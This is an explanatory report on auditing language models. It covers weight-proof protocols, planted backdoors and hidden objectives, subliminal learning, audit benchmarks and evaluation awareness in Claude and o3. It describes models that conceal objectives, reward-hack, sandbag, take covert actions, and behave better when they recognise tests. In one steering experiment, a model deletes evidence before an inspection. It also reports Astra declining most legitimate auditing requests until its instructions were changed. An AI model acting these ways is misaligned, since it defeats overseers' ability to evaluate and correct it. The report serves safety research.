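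Generating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same requests with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Few companies would pay for that on every reply, but they may not need to, because customers could demand proofs for a random sample of replies after receiving them. If a provider had used the wrong weights for 1% of its replies, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such reply. The provider could not produce a valid proof for a reply that the model it had committed to would not have given.

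### Restrictions on the prototype

A FlashProve request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, while people often give commercial models whole documents. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) adds that FlashProve covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Most commercial products instead sample from several likely tokens, so this version could not produce a proof for many of their replies.

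FlashProve also uses integer arithmetic. Anthropic's team took a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and converted it to integers. Integer sums come out the same in any order, which removes the numerical noise that complicates other checks. But the integer model differs slightly from the one most services run, and the two may produce different tokens when scores are close. A provider would have to serve the integer version or accept that some genuine replies would fail the check.

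Because the provider generates the proof after the reply, a customer may act on a tampered reply before learning that no valid proof exists. The customer also needs the complete input to check a proof. In most chat products, that input includes a secret system prompt, which the provider would have to reveal or find a way to hide inside the proof.

Customers must also trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team wrote one verifier in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a faster one in C++ for everyday use. Both gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match, and that a person still has to compare them.

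Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic as calling the work "intermediate progress". The company has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its products.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows which weights produced a reply, but not what those weights contain. If a company published the fingerprint of a model with a backdoor, the replies that the backdoor caused would still come with valid proofs.

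The incidents of 2025 show where such proofs would and would not help. OpenAI could have proved that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o produced each flattering reply. Customers would have learned from a new fingerprint in April that the model had changed, but not how. In Anthropic's case, the compiler bug sometimes caused Claude to output the wrong token. If Claude had used greedy decoding, Anthropic could not have produced valid proofs for those replies, and the missing proofs might have exposed the fault sooner than the company's evaluations did.

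Fingerprints could also show whether a product runs the same model that third parties evaluated. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running so that auditors and users can check this. An outside evaluator could ask for a proof with each test reply, and customers could later check their own replies against the same fingerprint. An auditor who inspects the weights directly would also have to confirm that the provider calculated the fingerprint from those weights. Otherwise, the provider could show the auditor one model and calculate the fingerprint from another.

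Regulators could use the same method to check that a company's chips were serving an approved model. But Sun points out that the proofs would show only that the company had done that work, and that it could still be training a different model at the same time.

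## Experiments with deliberately hidden properties

When an auditor inspects a commercial model and reports no hidden behaviour, nobody can check whether the report is correct, because nobody has a full list of the model's behaviours. Researchers therefore test auditing methods by planting a property in a model and asking investigators to find it. Since the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often a method finds the property and how often it raises a false alarm. They call these test models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

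### A backdoor that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt was set in 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was set in 2024. A company that tested such a model only with prompts set in 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers then tried to remove this backdoor with standard safety training. They trained the models further on examples of safe behaviour, rewarded replies that people preferred, and trained the models on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the backdoor survived all three methods.

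The likely reason is that training changes a weight only if the weight affects outputs on the training examples. This is why a training step on x = 1 did not change the second neuron in the earlier two-neuron network. Safety training on prompts without the trigger probably left the backdoor unchanged for a similar reason, although the parts of a language model overlap far more than these two neurons do.

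MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) later found that linear probes could predict from a model's activations whether the backdoor was active. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random prompt with the trigger would score higher than a random prompt without it more than 99% of the time. If triggers are rare, most alarms could still be false. For example, if one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a probe that catches every trigger but also flags 1% of other prompts will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

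Someone with only a chat window could also have found this backdoor by telling the model the year was 2024 and asking for code, though the hard part would have been thinking to try that year.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A property can also enter a model through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues passed a preference from one model, the teacher, to another, the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic procedure:

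1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing the sequence 378, 232, 489.
3. The researchers discard any response that contains more than numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student then names the teacher's favourite animal more often than before, although its training data never mentioned animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, but for only four animals in open-weight models.

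Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student started from different random weights. A toy calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 1. Its output for number prompts is u + v, and its score for cats is 3u. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises u to 2, so its cat score goes from 3 to 6 and its number output from 2 to 3.

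The student starts with the same weights and learns only to output 3 for number prompts. Gradient descent raises u and v equally, to 1.5 each, which lifts the student's cat score to 4.5. A student that started differently could use the two weights differently. If its cat score were 3u − 3v, the same training would leave that score at zero.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is necessary, because only similar internal structures let the student trace the same shift in numbers back to the same preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start greatly strengthens the effect but is not strictly required. They used small open-weight models that differ in known ways, and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

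| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

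The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. The median gain was 0.8 percentage points, which would rarely matter, but one student gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting weights and a different data order.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction added to them. They found that the effect depended on the size of the correction and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did observe the effect when training all the weights, so it cannot be purely a product of LoRA.

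A preference can be strong in one setting and undetectable in another. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. When asked about animals under the same system prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. Under Qwen's default system prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%. A tester who tried only the default prompt would have missed the preference, even though the weights were identical in both tests.

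Testers can also look for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait may miss the effect. Testers with white-box access can search without guessing the trait in advance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from how fine-tuning changed the student's weights, without using the training data. Customers of a closed model cannot use this method because they don't have access to the weights.

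Two recent studies give further reason to doubt data screening. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen a hidden backdoor.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three of the four found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

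The game showed that people can find a planted objective without knowing what to look for. It is weaker evidence about how much access helps, because the teams differed in their members as well as their access, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again with different access. In another auditing game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

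Researchers have since replaced the human teams with language models, which can repeat the same investigation many times with different tools.

### Three models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use knowledge without stating it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, without revealing what the instruction says. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, but when asked directly, replies that it cannot tell the user's gender.

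A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, was given one exchange with the model that had the secret, along with the results of one investigative method. It got one guess if the secret was a word or gender, and five if it was an instruction. The white-box methods included sparse autoencoders and two simpler techniques. One of these, the logit lens, multiplies an activation vector from a middle layer by the output matrix, as if that layer were the last, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The other lists the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the vector.

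The strongest black-box methods changed what the model was writing. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model continues it. With user-persona sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, the model writes the user's next message. The idea is that training may have taught the model to keep the secret only in its own replies.

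The scores below are percentages, for prompts that demanded the secret outright:

| Information the auditor received | Access | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the exchange alone | black-box | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| logit lens | white-box | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| closest token embeddings | white-box | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| sparse autoencoder descriptions | white-box | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
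| replies with noise added to the activations | white-box | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| prefilled reply | black-box | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| user-persona sampling | black-box | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The two black-box methods almost always revealed the instruction and the gender, but every method mostly failed to reveal the secret word. An auditor who guessed the gender would be right 50% of the time.

White-box methods had a particular disadvantage on these prompts because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, in which case the secret may be missing from its activations. Ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, require the model to use what it knows. With these requests, the closest token embeddings raised the auditor's score for the secret word from 42% to 85%, and sparse autoencoder descriptions raised its score for gender from 52% to 85%. The same methods gave no such improvement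 when applied to the original models' activations, so the useful information came from the planted secrets.

Cywiński and colleagues count prefilling and user-persona sampling as black-box methods because they require only sending tokens to the model and reading the tokens it returns. But in an ordinary chat window, a customer cannot write the start of the model's reply or have the model write the customer's next message. An outside auditor may therefore need the provider's help to use these methods on a closed model, even though they don't require access to its weights.

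### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour either through conversations that demonstrated it or through documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either examples of suitable replies or a method called KTO, which also penalised admissions. These choices produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

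The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every set of tools. These are its success rates across all 56 models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | black-box | 35.5% |
| prefilling, user-persona sampling or text completion | black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
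| transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | black-box | 30.9% |
| prefilling, with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| user-persona sampling, with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| text completion, with a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
| steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside the chat format. The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the responses. Without the helper, the agent used these techniques poorly and never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

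Steering models towards honesty was counterproductive because it often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. Other white-box tools were more useful, but only on some models. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting faults. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

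The best tool depends on the behaviour. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with prefilling and a helper.

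In the other case, the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. With user-persona sampling and a helper, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the models kept writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench therefore measures both how much each tool can reveal and how well Haiku 4.5 uses it, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to miss less of what the tools reveal. Their tests did not include natural language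 autoencoders, which put a model's activations into words.

On models that had learned from demonstrations and then received KTO training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent's average success rate on these models was 22.2%.

### Reading weights directly

All the white-box tools in these comparisons use activations. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could learn what a network does from its weights alone. Given the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools, Astra identified the game the network had learned as Breakout, with 99% confidence.

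Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted these experiments by the strength of their evidence. Astra named the right game for all four networks and the right shape for all three image-generating networks. Both samples are small, and the format of the inputs made the games easier to recognise. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that each input corresponded to a square on the game's grid and carried a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". Three lines of code could turn the weights into a heat map of each game. In Breakout, the agent's weights formed a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves.

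In the experiment closest to an audit, Astra had to find a sycophantic model. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When the researchers let it see the model's attention patterns on texts of its choice, it picked the sycophantic model from all three pairs, which random guessing would do one time in eight.

Astra's best-known result involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that repeated itself until it ran out of tokens in 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Astra could run code on the weights and test the model on a limited number of problems. It traced the loops to a direction in the activations and changed 0.016% of the weights to counteract that direction. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

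The edit shows that an investigator who has the weights can repair a natural fault, not only a planted one. It is weaker evidence that investigators can discover faults, because Qwen's documentation already warned of the loops and they were obvious in the model's answers. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, achieved the same result with a standard optimisation method, changing only an eighth as many weights. Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher would have taken much the same approach as Astra.

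### Access to weights and the ability to compute

The Astra experiments combined two advantages, seeing a network's weights and being able to run calculations. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) separated them. The researchers trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights to predict whether patients would die within a month of a brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, so the researchers could choose which relationships the data contained. In some networks, for instance, the risk rose once a certain laboratory value passed 6, while in others it rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

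Astra then had to describe each network. In one condition, it received the weights as text and had no tools. In the others, it had a calculator that could run code and provided either the weights and the predictions or only the predictions. Liu and Yang also trained a network on data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients, and asked Astra to find groups with distorted risks.

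| What Astra had | Planted relationships recovered | Distorted group found | False alarms on an undistorted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights as text, no calculator | 4 of 6, in networks with 3,457 weights | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| calculator, weights and predictions | 27 of 27, in networks with up to 38,401 weights | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| calculator and predictions only | 12 of 12, in networks with up to 38,401 weights | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

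Astra did as well without the weights as with them when it had a calculator. Without a calculator, it recovered every relationship in networks with 353 weights but became unreliable on networks with 3,457. It reported that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, and instead described how the network behaved around one typical patient. That description was accurate for similar patients but misleading for others.

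Liu and Yang reordered the neurons in two of the smallest networks and reversed the signs of half of them. These changes alter every weight but not the function each network computes, because the neurons use tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Astra still found the same relationships at almost the same strength, so it did more than recognise familiar patterns in the numbers.

How often Astra refused also depended on the instructions. Given a one-sentence instruction, it declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair distortions, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. An auditor who counted the refusals as failures would have badly underestimated Astra's ability to do these tasks.

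Repairing the distorted network did require the weights, and Astra was least successful at this. With the calculator, it corrected most of the distortion but noticeably changed the predictions for other patients, and a simple program did slightly better than Astra.

Liu and Yang mention a study by Nusrat and Nusrat with a conflicting result. Given only the weights, Claude Opus 5.5 named a planted flaw in 16 of 18 small networks for planning radiotherapy. It did worse with a limited number of queries and no tools. Liu and Yang suggest that the results differ because the budget for queries and computation matters more than whether an auditor can see the weights. Outsiders do not control that budget on a commercial model. A provider can limit the number of queries or, as OpenAI does with Astra, apply stricter refusals to users it considers high risk.

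### Audits by queries alone

In the companion study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on real patient data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. Astra audited all 32 models three times through a calculator that returned only their predictions.

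Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Astra also wrote a formula for each model that reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the model's predictions, compared with 95.9% for a formula written by an analyst. Repeating the test on two neural networks with access to their weights raised the figure only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

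Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60% failed. Most of the failures described real but small effects, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. An auditor who does not know whether anything is wrong would therefore have to check each report before acting on it. The auditor could do this with queries alone, since they are enough to test any claim about a model's predictions.

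A program written to find the flaws found all 24, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for. Astra's instructions named the same three kinds, without mentioning that anyone had planted them. The study therefore does not show how well Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described.

### From small networks to language models

Liu and Yang's results are strong evidence that auditors of small clinical models often don't need the weights, but searching a language model's possible inputs is far harder. Their larger simulated networks had 20 inputs, which form 190 pairs, so an auditor could test every pair at three values per input with 190 × 9 = 1,710 predictions. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens forms more than 16 billion ordered pairs, and a trigger could be longer than two tokens.

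The planted distortions also affected many patients. If a distortion affects 4% of patients, a random sample of 100 has a 98% chance of including at least one affected patient. But a random sample of 100 prompts to a language model may not include a rare trigger.

Size weakens the case for relying on queries, but it also makes the weights harder to read. Llama 3.1 70B has about 20 million times as many weights as the networks on which Astra became unreliable without a calculator. Takehi and colleagues let Astra work on a language model with 800 million weights, but Astra needed code and test runs to find the cause of the loops.

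AuditBench and the secret-keeping experiments used models with 9 to 70 billion weights, so their results are a better guide to commercial products. Black-box tools also performed best in these experiments, although how researchers planted the properties affected the comparison.

### Planted and natural properties

A deliberately planted property can be unusually easy to find by examining the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal representations. In an earlier version of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box methods did unrealistically well on the secret-word model because its activations leaned towards the secret whatever the topic. The advantage shrank after they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A property that develops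 gradually over long training may be spread more widely through the weights.

Planting a behaviour can also make it easier for black-box tools to find. Text completion with a helper found over 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents, probably because a model that writes freely tends to reproduce documents like those it was trained on. It gave much smaller gains on models that had learned from demonstrations. If a behaviour developed by accident, like GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, the training data may contain no document that describes it.

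The way researchers choose planted behaviours also favours black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their models on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its hidden behaviour, and all 56 models showed it more strongly than the original Llama. An investigator who asked the right questions could therefore see every behaviour in the benchmark in ordinary replies. Nobody can run the same check for an unknown property of a commercial model. Inspecting the weights and activations is another way to look for such a property, but the backdoor theorems show that this can also fail.

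## What developers find when they inspect their own models

Most public evidence about the internals of commercial models comes from the companies' own research papers and system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. These documents describe real products rather than models with planted faults. But each company chooses which analyses of its own products to publish, and outsiders can seldom repeat them. Companies do publish unflattering results, which are easier to believe than reassuring ones. Much of the most detailed evidence is about Anthropic's Claude models.

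The models also help produce some of this evidence. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software their developers used to evaluate them, which would give a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) a chance to sabotage its own tests.

The findings that matter most to outsiders concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still misbehave in ordinary use. Testers can take this recognition into account if the model mentions the test in its reasoning or answer, but otherwise they have to look for signs of it in the model's activations.

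### Unstated awareness in Mythos Preview

Anthropic looked for such signs in Claude Mythos Preview, using transcripts from its automated audits. In these audits, another language model puts Mythos Preview into simulated situations, often with an opportunity to do something harmful. The analysis had four steps:

1. A language model acting as judge removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring.
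2. A judge checked each of the remaining replies, including the reasoning text, for any statement that the situation was a test.
3. The researchers took the activations from the punctuation mark just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write next.
4. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words, described each one, and a judge looked for references to a test in the descriptions.

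Anthropic found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns (a turn is one reply by the model), ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that awareness was unstated in 6.5% of turns and stated in 0.8%. The remaining 0.3 percentage points are probably turns in which both methods found awareness, since Anthropic's chart has a separate category for those.

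The percentage would be much higher if it were measured over a unit larger than a single turn. If every turn had an independent 6.5% chance of unstated awareness, a five-turn conversation would have a 29% chance of containing at least one such turn. Anthropic found unstated awareness in 28.7% of separate conversations, and some form of it in most full investigations. However, an investigation can contain several conversations, and some ended with a debriefing that discussed testing openly.

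As a control, the researchers applied the same method to 465 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. They found unstated awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. This suggests that the verbalizer does not flag such awareness indiscriminately. But ordinary programming is very different from the audit scenarios, and Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

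In one scenario, Mythos Preview worked as a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a customer tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the verbalizer described the situation as a safety evaluation. Most people would probably have suspected a test too, so the result may reflect the scenario as much as the model. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in behaviour between the scenarios that produced the most unstated awareness of being tested and the others.

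### Suppressing the signs of awareness

For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering to find out whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. Researchers recorded the model's activations for a sentence about an assistant undergoing a test and for a similar sentence about an assistant having a conversation, then took the difference as a vector representing testing. They made several such vectors, also chose some sparse autoencoder features that seemed related to tests, and pushed the model's activations away from each in turn.

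The researchers used 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it appears that nobody will notice. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80% of its responses and never took a harmful action. Every vector made it mention tests less often. Most left the rate of harmful actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the most effective raised it to 8–9%. Steering with ten random features of the same strength produced no harmful actions.

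By the rule of three, 100 clean responses give an upper bound of about 3% on the true rate, so the rise to 8–9% is unlikely to be due to chance. But 8–9% is the highest result from several vectors, so it probably overstates the typical effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering.

In one honeypot scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had apparently leaked a company's techniques and could delete the evidence before an inspection. It refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the vector that represents being tested, the model deleted the evidence. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal, but Anthropic notes that suppressing the vector may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

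The researchers later ran similar experiments on Opus 4.6 and on an early version of Mythos Preview:

| Model | Where steering increased misbehaviour | Where it had little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | honeypots: from 0% to at most 8–9% | financial crimes: 0% with and without steering |
| Opus 4.6 | audits: moderately more cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions | blackmail, framing somebody for a crime and research sabotage: near zero throughout |
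| Mythos Preview, early version | audits: moderately more cooperation with misuse | deception, power-seeking and self-preservation: limited effects |

The lack of effect in the last column is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears. In the blackmail test on Opus 4.6, steering almost eliminated the model's statements about being tested, but Anthropic reports that unstated awareness of the test remained fairly common, so the model may have behaved well because it still recognised the test.

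The increases can also be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may use signs of a test to recognise attempted misuse, since suspicious requests often look like tests. If so, it would use the same signs with real customers, and suppressing its representations of them would make it look less safe than it is in practice. Awareness of being tested could also just make a model more likely to draw on its ethical principles. The experiments show that these representations can influence behaviour, but not that the model is deliberately deceiving its testers.

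### Editing o3's reasoning

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, studied the same question with OpenAI by editing text instead of activations. They measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to its task. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

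The starting rates differ, probably because the researchers removed this reasoning from responses that already contained it and inserted it into others. Removing and inserting it changed the rates in opposite directions, which is good evidence that what o3 writes about being tested affects what it does next. The effect was only partial, since o3 still took covert actions in 18.6% of cases after the researchers inserted reasoning about a test.

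Removing the text may also leave awareness in the activations, so the experiment may underestimate the full effect. The edits did not require access to activations, but an ordinary customer of a closed model could not make them because, as Apollo Research points out, an experimenter must be able to alter the model's raw reasoning before it continues.

### Why Apollo drew no conclusion about Opus 4.6

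Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo found no severe misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo decided that learning much would require substantial further experiments, which would take too long to develop. It gave no formal assessment, and it and Anthropic agreed on a statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

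A simple calculation shows why clean results can be worth so little:

odds of safe after test = odds of safe before test × P(clean result | safe) / P(clean result | unsafe)

Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, while an unsafe one misbehaves in half the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the others. If the unsafe model recognises no tests, each clean result doubles the odds that the model being tested is safe, so ten independent clean results multiply those odds by 1,024. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in only 5% of all tests, so ten clean results multiply the odds by only about 1.7.

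The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for random guessing.

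Apollo found that the model often mentioned testing, while the institute found that the same model rarely did. They used different scenarios and perhaps different versions of the model, so the rate in one set of tests does not reliably predict the rate in another. The institute's results also show that a model can mention tests less often while getting better at recognising them. An outsider who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

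METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results. METR also pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed.

Evaluation awareness persisted in Anthropic's later models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed on 9 June, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as significant, and said that Mythos 5 did not always put either into words. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internals also indicated that the model sometimes recognised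 an action as a transgression while carrying it out.

With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it was less certain after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change came from observed behaviour rather than from a discovery in the models' activations.

### Turning activations into sentences

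The verbalizer that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview is half of a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method in May. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, whose features researchers have to interpret, it describes an activation vector in a few short paragraphs:

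1. Researchers run the model under study on some text and save one activation vector, h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
2. They feed h into the verbalizer, a modified copy of the model, in place of a token's embedding. The verbalizer writes an explanation, z, without seeing the original text.
3. A reconstructor, another modified copy, reads only the explanation and produces a new vector, AR(z).
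4. The researchers compare the two vectors and adjust both copies to make them more similar.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to a small distance. Progress is measured by the fraction of variance explained:

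FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

Suppose the mean activation is (1, 1), the original vector is (3, 1) and the reconstruction is (2, 1). The squared distance from the original is 1 for the reconstruction and 4 for the mean, so the FVE for this vector is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The autoencoders in the paper reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions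 became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

### What the method found in Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a despairing message about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. The explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

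This is some of the best evidence for the method because the researchers could confirm the hypothesis without relying on the explanations. Customers could have seen the Russian replies but could not have searched Anthropic's training data for the cause.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also measures unstated evaluation awareness. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test. By this measure, 16% of responses on a test of destructive coding showed awareness, although the model never mentioned a test in its text. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website, from users who had agreed to share their data.

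Because the method checks 50 tokens per response, wrongly flagging 1% of explanations would lead it to flag about 39% of responses even if none involved awareness. If errors are independent, the low figure for real conversations implies an error rate there below about 0.02% per explanation. The error rate could be higher on text that resembles a benchmark, where the method found the most awareness.

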